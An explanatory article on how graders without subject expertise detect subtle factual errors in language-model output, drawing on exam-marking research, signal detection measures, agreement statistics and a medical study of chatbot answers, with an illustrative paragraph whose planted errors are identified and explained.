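# Detecting subtle factual errors in machine-generated work without subject expertise

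## What a subtle error is and how error detection is measured

Error detection in machine-generated work means finding the false statements and invalid steps in answers, reports, summaries and solutions written by a language model. A language model is a program that produces text from patterns extracted from a very large body of text, and its mistakes are usually as fluent as the rest of its writing. The people who judge this work often do not know the subject. For example, an office worker may have to decide whether to pass on a summary of a technical study, or a paid annotator without medical training may rate medical answers.

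A subtle error is a false claim or an invalid step that fits its surroundings well enough that a general reader would not notice it. Graders judge claims, which are the smallest statements that can be true or false by themselves. A grader is anyone who judges submitted work, such as an examiner, annotator or peer reviewer. A non-expert is a grader who could not have produced or corrected the work from their own knowledge.

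The machine-written paragraph below summarises a real article about two eye specialists and how far they agreed. Three of its claims are wrong.

> Two veterinary ophthalmologists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged from each eye whether the dog should breed. They gave the same verdict on 53 eyes, an agreement of 83%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes passed. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that about half the eyes passed, kappa rose to 0.91. The ophthalmologists also examined 58 right eyes, so the study has 118 independent observations.

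A grader can catch the first error with a calculator, since 53 out of 60 is 88%, but has to check the article to catch the second. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives the rebalanced kappa as 0.77. The figure 0.91 also appears in the article, but for the right eyes, so a hurried grader who searches for the number will find it and may mark the claim as correct.

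The third error is harder to detect. The sum is right (60 plus 58 is 118) and both counts match the article, but the word "independent" is wrong. Two eyes of one dog tend to resemble each other, so treating them as separate cases makes the result look more certain than it is. A grader has to recognise that the article's passage on this problem applies here. Some non-experts would notice the error through common sense, but most would probably not question the word.

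### Sorting errors by what it takes to find them

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) describes 20 patterns of error found in a language-model system's answers when scientists asked it about their own papers. The system ran on Mixtral, an older open model, so the study is a better guide to the kinds of error than to how often current systems make them. Most examples in the table come from this study or from the paragraph about the dogs.

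| Error | Example | What a grader needs to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A reference with a real journal and plausible authors that matches no publication | A search for the reference |
| Real source that does not say what the work claims | A finding from one paper under the name of another | The cited source, open at the right passage |
| Altered number or name | Differences "as large as 16%" where the paper has 1% to 14% | The source |
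| Missing condition | "Kappa values are comparable between studies", without "if the verdicts are similarly balanced" | A source that states the condition, or trained judgement |
| Invalid step | From 118 eyes to 118 independent observations | Logic in easy cases, trained judgement in the rest |
| Arithmetic slip | 53 of 60 as 83% | A calculator |
| Omission that misleads | An accurate account of a microphone array's trials that leaves out the main test | The source, and a sense of what matters in it |

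A grader can find some errors from the text alone, including arithmetic slips, contradictions between two passages and some invalid steps. Errors that are much harder to detect sometimes appear right beside them. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, a system asked about "BVI noise" expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction". Anyone can see that the initials don't match. The answer then discussed monopole terms where the physics involves dipole terms, an error that a non-expert would not recognize.

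Invented sources rarely look odd on the page, so finding them requires a search. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, a 2026 study of four models, describes how they are usually constructed, with a well-known venue that never published the title, surnames from the right field that never appeared together on such a paper, and a title that nearly copies a real one. Each part looks correct by itself. Even specialists miss these errors. Of the ten scientists who tested the schema of Martin-Boyle and colleagues, only one noticed false citation details unprompted, after seeing a mistake in their own name. With a list of questions to work through, eight noticed them according to the study's table, though its text names only five.

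A claim can be true even if its citation is false, so *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats the two as different failures, and a grader needs to judge each. When the source does exist, the claim may differ from it on what happened, who or what was involved, or circumstances such as time and place, or the source may not contain the claim at all. These categories roughly follow *Where did you get that?* (2025), a study of how to trace summaries back to their sources. The last case is difficult for a non-expert. *HAD* (2025), a classification of model errors, separates claims that contradict established knowledge from fabrications, such as a made-up quotation from a real person, which reliable sources can neither confirm nor refute. A grader can stop searching once a source contradicts the claim, but searches for a fabrication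 keep failing, and nothing in the text indicates when to stop.

A grader needs trained judgement to catch an error when an answer is well worded and consistent but wrong in substance. One answer explained, in textbook-like language, that a diffractive optic changes light through "reflection, refraction, absorption, and diffusion". The expert pointed out that such a device works by diffraction, which the list leaves out. Omissions often require trained judgement too, because a grader must know what should be present to notice that it is missing.

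These boundaries depend on which sources the grader has. If a textbook states the missing condition in plain words, a non-expert who has the textbook can catch an error that would otherwise require an expert. Much of what non-experts can achieve depends on having sources like this.

### Counting what a grader finds

A grader either flags a claim or accepts it, and the claim is either wrong or correct. Four measures follow:

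- Detection rate = wrong claims flagged ÷ all wrong claims. Machine-learning papers call it recall.
- False alarm rate = correct claims flagged ÷ all correct claims.
- Precision = wrong claims flagged ÷ all claims flagged.
- Overall accuracy = (wrong claims flagged + correct claims accepted) ÷ all claims.

Suppose a report contains 1,000 claims, of which 50 are wrong, and a grader has a detection rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The grader finds 10 of the errors and misses 40. It also wrongly flags about 9.5 of the 950 correct claims, so its precision is 10 ÷ 19.5, or 51%. Its overall accuracy is (10 + 940.5) ÷ 1,000, or 95.05%.

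Someone who accepts every claim without reading it scores 95%.

Accuracy is therefore close to useless when errors are rare, because it mostly reflects the correct claims. Precision has a different weakness: it changes with the share of errors in the work. If the same grader checks 1,000 claims of which 500 are wrong, precision rises to 95% (100 real errors, 5 false alarms), although the grader has not improved. A precision figure from a test set full of errors will not carry over to work that is mostly right. Detection rate and false alarm rate do not inherently depend on the share of errors, but they are only informative together, since a grader can reach a detection rate of 100% by flagging everything.

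### A sharper grader and a more suspicious one

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, separates two reasons why a grader might flag more errors. It assumes that each claim arouses some amount of doubt. Wrong claims arouse more doubt on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap, and the grader flags whatever exceeds a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, says how far the cut-off lies from the neutral point midway between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas, with H for the detection rate and F for the false alarm rate:

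d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.20) is −0.84 and z(0.01) is −2.33. A d′ of 0 means that the grader cannot tell wrong claims from correct ones. A positive c means that the grader is reluctant to flag claims, and a negative c means that the grader flags them readily. The grader above has a d′ of 1.48 and a c of 1.58, so they have some ability to detect errors but are very reluctant to flag them.

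That grader could come to find 25 of the 50 errors in either of two ways.

| Grader | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors found | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 20% | 1% | 10 | 9.5 | 51% | 95.05% | 1.48 | 1.58 |
| More suspicious | 50% | 6.9% | 25 | 65 | 28% | 91.0% | 1.48 | 0.74 |
| Sharper | 50% | 1% | 25 | 9.5 | 72% | 96.55% | 2.33 | 1.16 |

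The suspicious grader has only lowered the cut-off and is no better at telling which claims are wrong. (The sharper grader's c falls as well, because the neutral point shifts when the two averages move apart.) If a second check takes little effort, 65 false alarms may still be acceptable in exchange for catching 15 more errors, even though the suspicious grader is now less accurate than the person who reads nothing. Stanislaw and Todorov recount a similar approach in radiology, where radiologists who kept disagreeing about the same X-rays were told to go through all the images with a low cut-off and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

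Instructions mostly change the criterion. For example, definitions of reasonable doubt change how willing jurors are to convict without making them better at telling the guilty from the innocent. In *AutoData* (2026), a language model that annotates errors in training documents is similarly told to list only errors it is confident about, because false positives are worse than false negatives. This rule raises precision, but more errors are missed. Ability can also change while the criterion stays the same, as in the experiment titled *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*. Labels differ across misinformation studies. Some, including *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, treat true information as the signal, so a "false alarm" in those studies means believing something false.

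The formulas assume that doubt follows a normal curve for both kinds of claim, with equal spread. Testing this assumption requires graders to rate their confidence, not just flag or accept each claim. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite z. The common remedy replaces 0 with 0.5 ÷ n, where n is the number of claims of that type. On a test with five errors, this gives a grader who found none a detection rate of 10%, so d′ calculated from a handful of errors is unreliable.

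The same measures are also used to test whether people can distinguish human work from machine work. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) uses d′ to measure how well interrogators tell human answers from those of GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), training raised analysts' d′ for spotting machine-made images by 0.36 with no significant shift in the criterion, so they had become better at telling the images apart. This skill does not automatically transfer to judging correctness. If a machine wrote a whole report, knowing that does not help separate the 50 wrong claims from the 950 correct ones. People make factual errors too. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) classifies errors from newspaper corrections, and wrong units are among the characteristic types.

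### Agreement between graders, and the labels behind the scores

All these measures need reference labels, the verdicts that count as correct when someone scores a grader. Researchers commonly get them from several graders and report how far those graders agree. Raw agreement is misleading for the same reason as accuracy, since two people who flag nothing agree perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

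α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> ÷ D<sub>e</sub>

D<sub>o</sub> is the disagreement that occurred and D<sub>e</sub> the disagreement to expect if verdicts fell on claims by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0. For two graders with yes-or-no verdicts, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces it to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d ÷ (n₀ × n₁)

where d is the number of items on which the graders differ, n₀ and n₁ count the two verdicts over both graders, and n is their total. In his example two observers judge ten items and differ on four. They used one verdict 14 times and the other 6 times, so α = 1 − (19 × 4) ÷ (14 × 6) = 0.095, despite 60% agreement.

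The gap between raw agreement and alpha is far wider when errors are rare. If two graders like the first one in the table check the 1,000 claims independently, each flags about 20, they have about 2 flags in common, and they disagree on about 35 claims. Raw agreement is 96.5%. But with so few flags, chance alone would produce only about 38 disagreements, so alpha is 0.09. Real annotation shows the same pattern. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, a medical study by Cecil and Freedman (2026), graders agreed about 85% of the time and alpha was 0.15.

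The examinations of dogs' eyes show that an imbalance between passes and fails can itself lower the score. The examiners' 88% agreement gave a kappa, a close relative of alpha, of 0.18 when nearly all eyes passed and 0.77 after rebalancing. *Automatic Bone Removal in CBCT Scans of the Body Trunk* responds to this problem by making raw agreement the main figure, but in error detection that hides how well graders agree on the errors. It is better to report a separate figure for each verdict, as Kowalska and colleagues do. Their examiners' agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on fails. A low alpha does not show that graders were careless, but it is a good reason to check how well they agree on the errors.

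Reference labels can mark errors that aren't there and miss ones that are. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel descriptions. In-house experts checked 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. Missed errors can make a detector look less precise than it is. Cecil and Freedman scored an automatic detector against sections on which all the initial graders agreed, only six of which counted as errors, and its precision was 2%. After adjudicators gave a second judgement on disputed sections, the same detector's precision was 90%. The adjudicators had read the detector's comments before settling their verdicts, so the second figure may be too high.

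## How accurately non-specialists mark with a mark scheme

Public examinations give every marker a mark scheme, the examination board's list of acceptable answers and the marks each one earns. When British boards ran short of experienced examiners in some subjects in the 2000s, researchers tested whether other people could do the marking. They found that people with no background in a subject mark short, predictable answers almost perfectly. Accuracy falls when markers have to work out what an answer means, though usually by less for experienced examiners.

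### Graduates against experienced examiners

*The 'Marking Expertise' projects* (Suto and Nádas, 2007) compared expert and graduate markers on GCSE maths and physics, exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Each subject had six experts, who had taught it and marked exams in it, and six graduates, who had a relevant degree but had never taught or marked. A principal examiner, the senior examiner who leads the marking of a paper, marked the same answers, and those marks served as the reference labels.

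The graduates did about as well as the experts. The groups differed significantly on one of 20 maths questions and two of 13 physics questions, and those differences were small. With 33 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, one or two would look significant by chance even if the groups were equally good. But a study with twelve markers per subject could miss a modest gap.

These graduates knew the subject. Someone with a physics degree can answer a GCSE physics question without the mark scheme, so the study tests whether teaching and marking experience matter, but not whether subject knowledge does.

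The graduates also had help. Everyone first marked 15 practice answers to each question, then attended a standardisation meeting where the principal examiner spent five to six hours going through the questions and the difficulties that had come up. They then marked 50 new answers to each question. Suto, Greatorex and Nádas (2009), in *Thinking about making the right mark*, compared the marking before and after the meeting. The table gives the share of answers that received exactly the principal examiner's mark. On simple questions the marker only has to find the right answer on the page, while complex ones also require interpretation.

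| Markers | Simple, before | Simple, after | Complex, before | Complex, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths experts | 95% | 93% | 88% | 87% |
| Maths graduates | 92% | 91% | 79% | 87% |
| Physics experts | 100% | 99% | 76% | 79% |
| Physics graduates | 96% | 99% | 67% | 77% |

On complex questions the graduates gained 8 points in maths and 10 in physics, which brought them level or nearly level with the experts, who hardly changed. Every marker attended the meeting, so some of the gain may come from practice rather than the meeting. The figures also measure only raw agreement with the principal examiner, so they do not show whether a marker who differed had missed an error or rejected a correct answer.

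Written explanations of real marking decisions may achieve much of what a training meeting does, at least for experienced markers. Suto and colleagues also analysed an experiment with 29 experienced examiners of AS-level biology, an examination for pupils of about 17. Each examiner received two of three kinds of training: a meeting, personal feedback, and copies of scripts they had just marked, showing the lead examiner's marks and written reasons. Agreement rose from 74% to between 77% and 80%, and no combination was significantly better than another. *Standardisation methods, mark schemes and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for the examinations regulator Ofqual, found the evidence on which features of training help "neither coherent nor strong".

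### Confidence is a poor guide

Suto and Nádas also asked the markers how confident they were. In maths, the experts were more confident than the graduates, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy in both groups. In physics, the two groups were equally confident. Physics experts who felt more confident after marking the main set of answers tended to be more accurate, whereas more confident graduates tended to be less accurate.

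Six people are too few to establish that confident beginners mark less accurately, but these results give no reason to trust a marker's work because the marker feels sure of it. Markers who thought they understood the mark scheme well were not noticeably more accurate, nor were those who reported taking longer.

In physics, markers who were accurate on simple questions were also accurate on complex ones, so Suto and Nádas suggest that exam boards could use simple questions to screen people before giving them harder work. They found no such overall pattern in maths, so a screening test would need a trial in each subject.

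### Why some answers are harder to mark

*Investigating the judgemental marking process* describes how researchers studied what marking involves by asking experienced examiners to think aloud as they marked GCSE maths and business studies. The researchers identified four main strategies, plus a fifth for checking that a blank answer really is blank.

| Strategy | What the marker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
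| Matching | Compares the response in a fixed place with the right answer | The letter B in a multiple-choice box |
| Scanning | Searches the whole answer for a detail in the mark scheme | A number somewhere in the working (simple), or a particular step of the calculation (complex) |
| Evaluating | Reads for meaning, structure and logic | An explanation of why a firm might cut its prices |
| Scrutinising | Works out how the pupil reached an unexpected or wrong answer, and whether it deserves credit | A wrong total that might come from a valid method and one slip |

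Matching needs no understanding of the subject, and neither does scanning for a number or a single word. Scanning for a step in a calculation does, because the step can take several forms and the marker has to recognise it in each. In evaluating, the marker must judge whether the pupil's answer means the same as the mark scheme, though the wording may be completely different. Scrutinising is the most demanding because the marker has to reconstruct the pupil's reasoning, and often has to read the answer several times and remains quite uncertain.

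A physics question printed alongside Suto and colleagues' article shows how a mark scheme can reduce this work. Pupils had to calculate the energy, in kilowatt hours, that three lamps use in 12 hours. The calculation is 0.018 × 12 × 3 = 0.648, which rounds to 0.65. The scheme also lists three other answers and what each should score, including 0.22, the result for a single lamp, and 648, which a pupil gets by leaving the power in watts. The examiner who wrote the scheme has already scrutinised these answers, so the marker only has to match the pupil's answer to one on the list.

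Suppose a pupil writes 0.054. This is 0.018 × 3, so the pupil has forgotten the 12 hours. The mistake resembles the one behind 0.22, but the scheme does not list it. A marker who can follow the calculation will probably see the similarity and consider whether it deserves the same credit, while one who can only compare numbers will give nothing.

After the meeting, the physics markers agreed with the principal examiner on 99% of answers to simple questions and 78% of answers to complex ones. Even the experts differed from the principal examiner on about one complex answer in five. Part of the drop may be because complex questions are probably worth more marks, which leaves more room for small disagreements. *A Review of Literature on Marking Reliability Research* likewise lists lower maximum marks among the features that may make marking more reliable.

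The type of strategy is only a rough guide to difficulty. Questions intended to be harder for pupils were also harder to mark. In a second study, Suto and Nádas asked the two principal examiners to name features that distinguished the questions and rate each question on them. The researchers then compared the ratings with the markers' accuracy. Four features helped to predict accuracy in maths:

- whether alternative answers were possible
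- how far the question had a context around it
- whether some marks depended on earlier ones
- how hard the principal examiner thought the question was to mark

In physics there were seven features: how much the pupil had to read, how much they had to write, the role of any diagram, whether the answer was a single letter, whether the scheme allowed a choice of responses, how long the question took to mark, and the principal examiner's estimate of difficulty. The study could not separate the features' effects. But the principal examiner's estimate appears in both lists, so it seems sensible to ask an expert which parts of a task will be hard to judge before giving the rest to someone else.

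### Markers who did not know the subject

Suto and Nádas planned a second project, on biology and business studies, to separate subject knowledge from experience. *Towards a new model of marking accuracy* (Suto and Nádas, 2008) reports the biology results. Five groups marked 50 answers to each of 23 questions from an International GCSE paper, after practice and at least one round of standardisation.

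| Markers | Number | Exact agreement with the principal examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced examiners | 8 | 94% |
| Biology teachers who had never marked | 9 | 92% |
| Biology graduates | 8 | 89% |
| Graduates in other subjects | 9 | 88% |
| People with no university education | 7 | 87% |

The fairest test of the effect of subject knowledge compares the two groups of graduates, since neither had taught or marked. Those with a biology degree were one percentage point more accurate. Most of the others had probably studied some biology at school, so they may have had some subject knowledge too.

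The gap between groups was larger on the complex questions than the overall averages suggest. All five groups marked the 13 simple questions almost perfectly, so nearly all the disagreement came from the ten complex ones, which need judgement to mark. Assuming perfect marking on the simple questions, the averages imply agreement on the complex questions of about 86% for experienced examiners, 75% for biology graduates, 72% for other graduates and 70% for people without a degree. If marking on the simple questions was slightly less than perfect, the true figures would be slightly higher. On this estimate, people without a degree gave the wrong mark on complex questions about twice as often as experienced examiners did.

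Suto and Nádas conclude that education matters more than experience. In their statistical models, a marker's highest qualification in *any* subject was the best predictor of accuracy, ahead of their highest qualification in biology, their teaching experience and their marking experience. They suggest that good marking depends mainly on following instructions and reading the mark scheme as its author intended, which graduates of any subject may be able to do.

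That ranking is hard to reconcile with the table, where the largest gap between neighbouring groups is between teachers and biology graduates who had never taught. Suto and Nádas attribute much of the apparent benefit of experience to education, because the more experienced markers also tended to be better educated. They may be right, but with about 40 markers it's hard to separate the effects of education and experience. The small difference between the graduate groups is better evidence than the ranking.

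Other studies support the finding on short answers. *Can we predict who will be a reliable marker?* (Meadows, 2006) describes an online trial by Whetton and Newton (2002) in which unskilled and semi-skilled markers judged answers of a word or two to selected questions from maths and English tests for Year 7, the first year of secondary school. After supervisors had adjudicated, the marks were very similar to those of expert markers, so the result applies to supervised non-specialists. Meadows doubted that the groups' marks would have differed even on more demanding questions, but the later biology results suggest that they might have. Smaller trials in chemistry and French listening also had good results with selected questions.

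Specialists can also mark outside their own field. Pointer, a researcher at the examination board AQA, studied a GCSE science paper on which the same examiners marked biology, chemistry and physics. He checked their marking with seeds, which are answers that senior examiners have already marked and that the board mixes into an examiner's work. *Who should mark our science exams?* (Pointer, 2014) concentrates on the 125 seeds that were hardest to mark. Biologists had about a 93% chance of marking an item of average difficulty correctly, whichever science it came from. Results for chemists and physicists varied more, but all the confidence intervals overlapped. Pointer's *A Rasch analysis of the quality of marking of GCSE Science* calls the differences "minor at worst". The study supports moving graders between neighbouring subjects, but it provides little evidence about people with no science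 background, because these examiners all had one and had chosen to mark a combined paper.

### Essays and other long answers

Lay readers can learn to score some kinds of essay. *Qualifying Essay Readers for an Online Scoring Network (OSN)* (Powers, Kubota and colleagues, 1998) compared experienced and inexperienced readers of essays that asked candidates to discuss an issue. According to Meadows, the experienced readers taught university courses in writing or critical thinking, while the inexperienced ones had a bachelor's degree but lacked the usual credentials. All of them scored one set of essays before training and another afterwards. Training helped the inexperienced readers most, and many of them then scored as accurately as the experienced ones. Several had done so before training. A smaller companion study, *Qualifying Readers for the Online Scoring Network* (Powers, Kubota and colleagues,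 1998), had similar results with essays that analysed an argument.

The standard was generous, however. Powers and colleagues suggested a pass mark of about 90% and counted a score as accurate if it was within one point of the established score. On a six-point scale, someone who gave every essay a 4 would be counted as accurate on every essay with an established score of 3, 4 or 5.

Marking these essays also differs from finding factual errors, because the essays test reasoning and writing, which an educated lay reader can judge without specialist knowledge. The same applies to a 1980 American study that Meadows reviews, in which professors of English marked essays only slightly more consistently than professors of other subjects. These results do not show that a lay reader could find a false statement about pharmacology in an otherwise good essay.

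In *Is teaching experience necessary for reliable marking?*, Royal-Dawson and Baird (2006) had 57 people mark the work of 98 pupils on the national English test for 14-year-olds. The markers were 17 English graduates, 16 trainee teachers, 15 teachers and 9 experienced markers. All had English degrees, so this study also varies experience rather than subject knowledge.

The graduates' total marks differed from the chief marker's by 7.0 points out of 100 on average, and the experienced markers' by 6.9. Each group gave the same overall level as the chief marker to about 59% of pupils. The groups differed mainly on two Shakespeare tasks. The graduates' marks had an average correlation with the chief marker's of 0.78 on the reading task and 0.74 on the writing task, compared with 0.86 and 0.80 for the experienced markers. Royal-Dawson and Baird think teachers had an advantage because they knew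 what to expect from pupils who had followed the course.

So graduates matched experienced markers on levels partly because the experienced markers disagreed with the chief marker so often. Matching an expert's accuracy on a long answer can therefore be a low standard. The chief marker's verdict may also be open to dispute. *Which is better*, a study of whether the pooled marks of less experienced examiners can rival a principal examiner's, points out that exam boards implicitly treat the principal examiner's mark as absolutely correct.

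### How much of the expertise is in the mark scheme

The biology results suggest that a mark scheme provides much of the expertise needed for marking, since graduates in other subjects did not do much worse than biology graduates. *Tools for the trade* (Greatorex, Baird and Bell, 2002) reviews research that supports this view, including one study in which more specific mark schemes made marking more reliable. In another, agreement among examiners of English as a foreign language was already high, and extra rounds of training and feedback did not improve it. Its author argued that the mark scheme itself has a strong standardising effect.

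None of the studies here had the same markers mark the same answers with and without a scheme, so they can't show how much of the necessary expertise a scheme supplies, but they do indicate where a scheme is no longer enough.

In a second question printed with Suto and colleagues' article, pupils must name three structures that root cells have and bacterial cells lack. The mark scheme lists the nucleus, mitochondria, the Golgi body and several others. "Cell wall" earns a mark only if the pupil adds that it is made of cellulose, since bacteria have cell walls too. Someone who has never heard of a Golgi body can apply the scheme correctly.

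But suppose a pupil answers "peroxisomes". The answer is right, because plant cells have them and bacteria do not, but it isn't on the list. A biologist would give the mark, while a marker relying on the list would probably refuse it, which is a false alarm. Another pupil might answer "ribosomes". This is wrong, because bacteria have ribosomes too. Theirs are smaller, so the scheme accepts "larger ribosomes". But the rejected answers include "cell wall" and not "ribosomes", so a non-specialist could easily take "larger" for an optional detail and accept the answer.

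Long answers make this problem worse. Royal-Dawson and Baird argue that nobody can list every acceptable response to an essay question, so the criteria become vague and the marker has to fill the gaps. They propose that trained people without subject knowledge could mark any question with exhaustive criteria, even if the content is highly specialised. Where the criteria are vague, the marker should know the subject, and where the answer also depends on a particular course, the marker should have taught that course. They base this proposal largely on the Shakespeare results and admit that it may be hard to tell in advance which kind of marker a question needs.

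Accurate marking is also a narrower skill than finding every error. In the question about root cells, a marker can find three listed structures and award full marks without considering whether the rest of the answer is true. A machine-written report could likewise include every point on a list and also contain false claims.

A mark scheme has to be written by someone who already knows the answer. That is worthwhile when thousands of pupils answer the same question, but people often ask a language model something because they do not know the answer. A written rubric can replace part of the scheme, but it does not list the right answers. Examiners start to scrutinise an answer when it is wrong or differs from what they expected, and a mark scheme lets even a non-specialist see that difference. Without right answers to compare against, a non-specialist may never scrutinise a fluent false claim.

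## How many errors graders find without a list of them

Most people who check machine-written work have no list of its errors. They read the text, flag whatever looks wrong, and cannot tell how many errors they have missed. Researchers can count the missed errors by comparing the flags with reference labels. In the medical and peer-review studies described here, no group found much more than a third of the errors, and professional training helped less than one might expect.

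### Chatbot answers to medical questions

The most detailed measurements come from the medical study by Cecil and Freedman, mentioned earlier for its low agreement between graders. They collected 541 answers from three language models (Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-4.1) to questions that a patient or parent might ask about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. GPT-4.1 was told to include a factual error in each of the 140 answers it wrote, so the number of errors doesn't measure how often current chatbots make them.

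Twenty people made the first pass: six AI researchers, six students training for medical professions and eight medical professionals. Each annotator rated an answer as a whole, then marked the sections (roughly, paragraphs or list items) that contained an error. The researchers and students had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. The guidelines described types of error and gave examples, but the annotators had no hint of what might be wrong in a particular answer.

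GPT-5 then checked the sections as an additional detector. It was told that errors were fairly rare and that it should be very confident before reporting one.

To get reference labels, the researchers pooled 834 doubtful sections. The annotators had disagreed about 402 of these, and GPT-5 alone had flagged another 389. Most of the remaining 43 came from answers with a planted error that everyone had missed. Two groups adjudicated the whole pool. The 21 medical experts judged each section from their own knowledge, and the 156 paid fact-checkers looked for published evidence. Both groups also read the comments from annotators or GPT-5. For sections outside the pool, the researchers kept the verdict the annotators had agreed on.

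| Grader | Detection rate, medical experts' labels | Precision | Detection rate, fact-checkers' labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | 21% | 87% | 20% | 75% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-5, median of nine fresh runs | 67% | 82% | 74% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, median of nine runs | 59% | 83% | 65% | 81% |

A typical annotator missed about four in five errors, and many of those in the pool were serious. Before reading any comments, the medical experts judged in 35% of cases that a section had an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

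The original GPT-5 figures overstate how many errors it finds, because GPT-5's own flags helped to build the reference labels. Suppose an answer has one error in each of two sections. GPT-5 flags the first section, and nobody flags the second. The adjudicators see only the first section, so the labels record one error and GPT-5 appears to have found them all.

Fresh runs avoid part of this problem, since their flags had no influence on the labels. On these runs, GPT-5's detection rate fell by four to six points. Its precision fell too, although some of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody adjudicated. A model probably flags many of the same things each time it runs, so Gemini, a different model, is a better test. Gemini's detection rate was still about three times that of an individual annotator.

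The annotators' flags also went into the pool. Their score leaves out errors nobody noticed, too, so their true detection rate could be below 20%.

There is also reason to think that 20% is too low. Under the guidelines, annotators did not need to verify references, but the medical experts' instructions gave non-existent publications as an example of a minor error. About a fifth of the sections that the adjudicators judged wrong had comments about citations. Annotators could therefore have missed some of these errors just by following the guidelines.

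The comments may also have led adjudicators to see errors that were not there. When the medical experts reconsidered a section, they were asked on the form to assume that the comments were correct. They found errors in 65% of cases before reading the comments and in 85% afterwards. But even if none of the later errors were real, and the annotators' correct flags all fell among the earlier ones, the annotators' detection rate would only rise to about 27%, so the comments cannot explain most of the misses.

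The medical experts found errors in 692 sections, roughly a third of those with claims, so the annotators' precision would be lower in work with fewer errors.

### Medical professionals on the first pass

The medical professionals found the smallest share of errors. In the table, the first figure in each pair is based on the medical experts' labels and the second on the fact-checkers'.

| Annotators | Number | Detection rate | Precision |
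|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 6 | 37% / 35% | 90% / 75% |
| Students in medical training | 6 | 22% / 23% | 89% / 80% |
| Medical professionals | 8 | 12% / 11% | 80% / 65% |

These figures are weak evidence about the groups. Each group was small and saw different sections, which were not assigned at random. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the professionals may have relied on memory, since they did not have to look anything up. If so, the differences in the table may reflect searching more than medical knowledge.

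The professionals may also have ignored slips they considered harmless, but that alone would not explain why they had the lowest precision of the three groups, unless their sections happened to contain fewer errors. Someone who flags only clear and serious errors should usually be right.

Medical experts did much better when the researchers gave them a suspect section to judge. These adjudicating experts knew that earlier reviewers had objected to something in each section, but they gave a first verdict before seeing the objections. At this stage they recognised about three-quarters of the errors they eventually accepted, compared with the 12% that the medical professionals had flagged on the first pass.

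This comparison involves different people, and the adjudicators had been told to expect problems. The medical experts eventually found errors in 83% of the pooled sections, so an adjudicator who was simply more suspicious would also have scored well. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a doctor could have recognised many of the errors missed on the first pass if something had drawn attention to them.

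One chatbot answer listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. An adjudicating doctor saw nothing wrong with it at first. After reading GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis is limited to the colon and does not typically cause greasy stools, the doctor agreed, explaining that the disease lies well beyond the part of the gut where absorption happens. The doctor evidently knew the anatomy but had not used that knowledge when first checking the answer.

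The medical experts said in 12% of their first verdicts that they would need to do research, and the fact-checkers said so in 35%. After their research, the fact-checkers sometimes disagreed with the medical experts. For example, a chatbot claimed that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue. The fact-checker found no mention of this on major clinics' websites and treated the claim as a fabrication, but the medical expert said that it was a possible complication.

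### Rating the answer as a whole

People often judge an answer as a whole, without considering each claim. The annotators in this study judged both the whole answer and each claim in it. Their overall rating ran from 1 to 3, where 3 meant the medical claims were accurate and 2 meant the answer was mostly accurate with some errors.

Cecil and Freedman compared the average rating of each answer with the share of its sections that contained errors. Ratings tended to fall as that share rose, but only loosely (the correlation was −0.39). Among answers with three or more sections and the highest possible average rating, most had an error in at least one section, and several had errors in more than half. Among answers with one or two sections, the most common rating was still "accurate" when every section contained an error.

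The correlation does not show how much better the same person would do working section by section. First-pass annotators gave the ratings, but adjudicators who could see the comments found most of the errors. An annotator who missed an error in the overall rating may well have missed it in the section too. The detection rate of about 20% comes from section-by-section marking, so dividing up the text is not enough by itself.

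The cause hardly matters to someone who receives only the ratings. Several careful readers could give an answer a high rating even when most of it contained errors.

### Errors missing from published datasets

Many researchers test error detectors on datasets that people annotated in a single pass. If the annotators missed an error, the dataset records the false claim as correct.

Cecil and Freedman looked for such errors in MedExpert, a dataset in which experts had marked mistakes in chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. They ran GPT-5 on it and gave medical experts 124 sections where GPT-5 disagreed with the published labels. GPT-5 had flagged 65 sections that the dataset treated as correct, and the experts found errors in 51 of them (78%). GPT-5 had accepted the other 59, which the dataset marked as wrong, and the experts confirmed that it had missed errors in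 32 of them.

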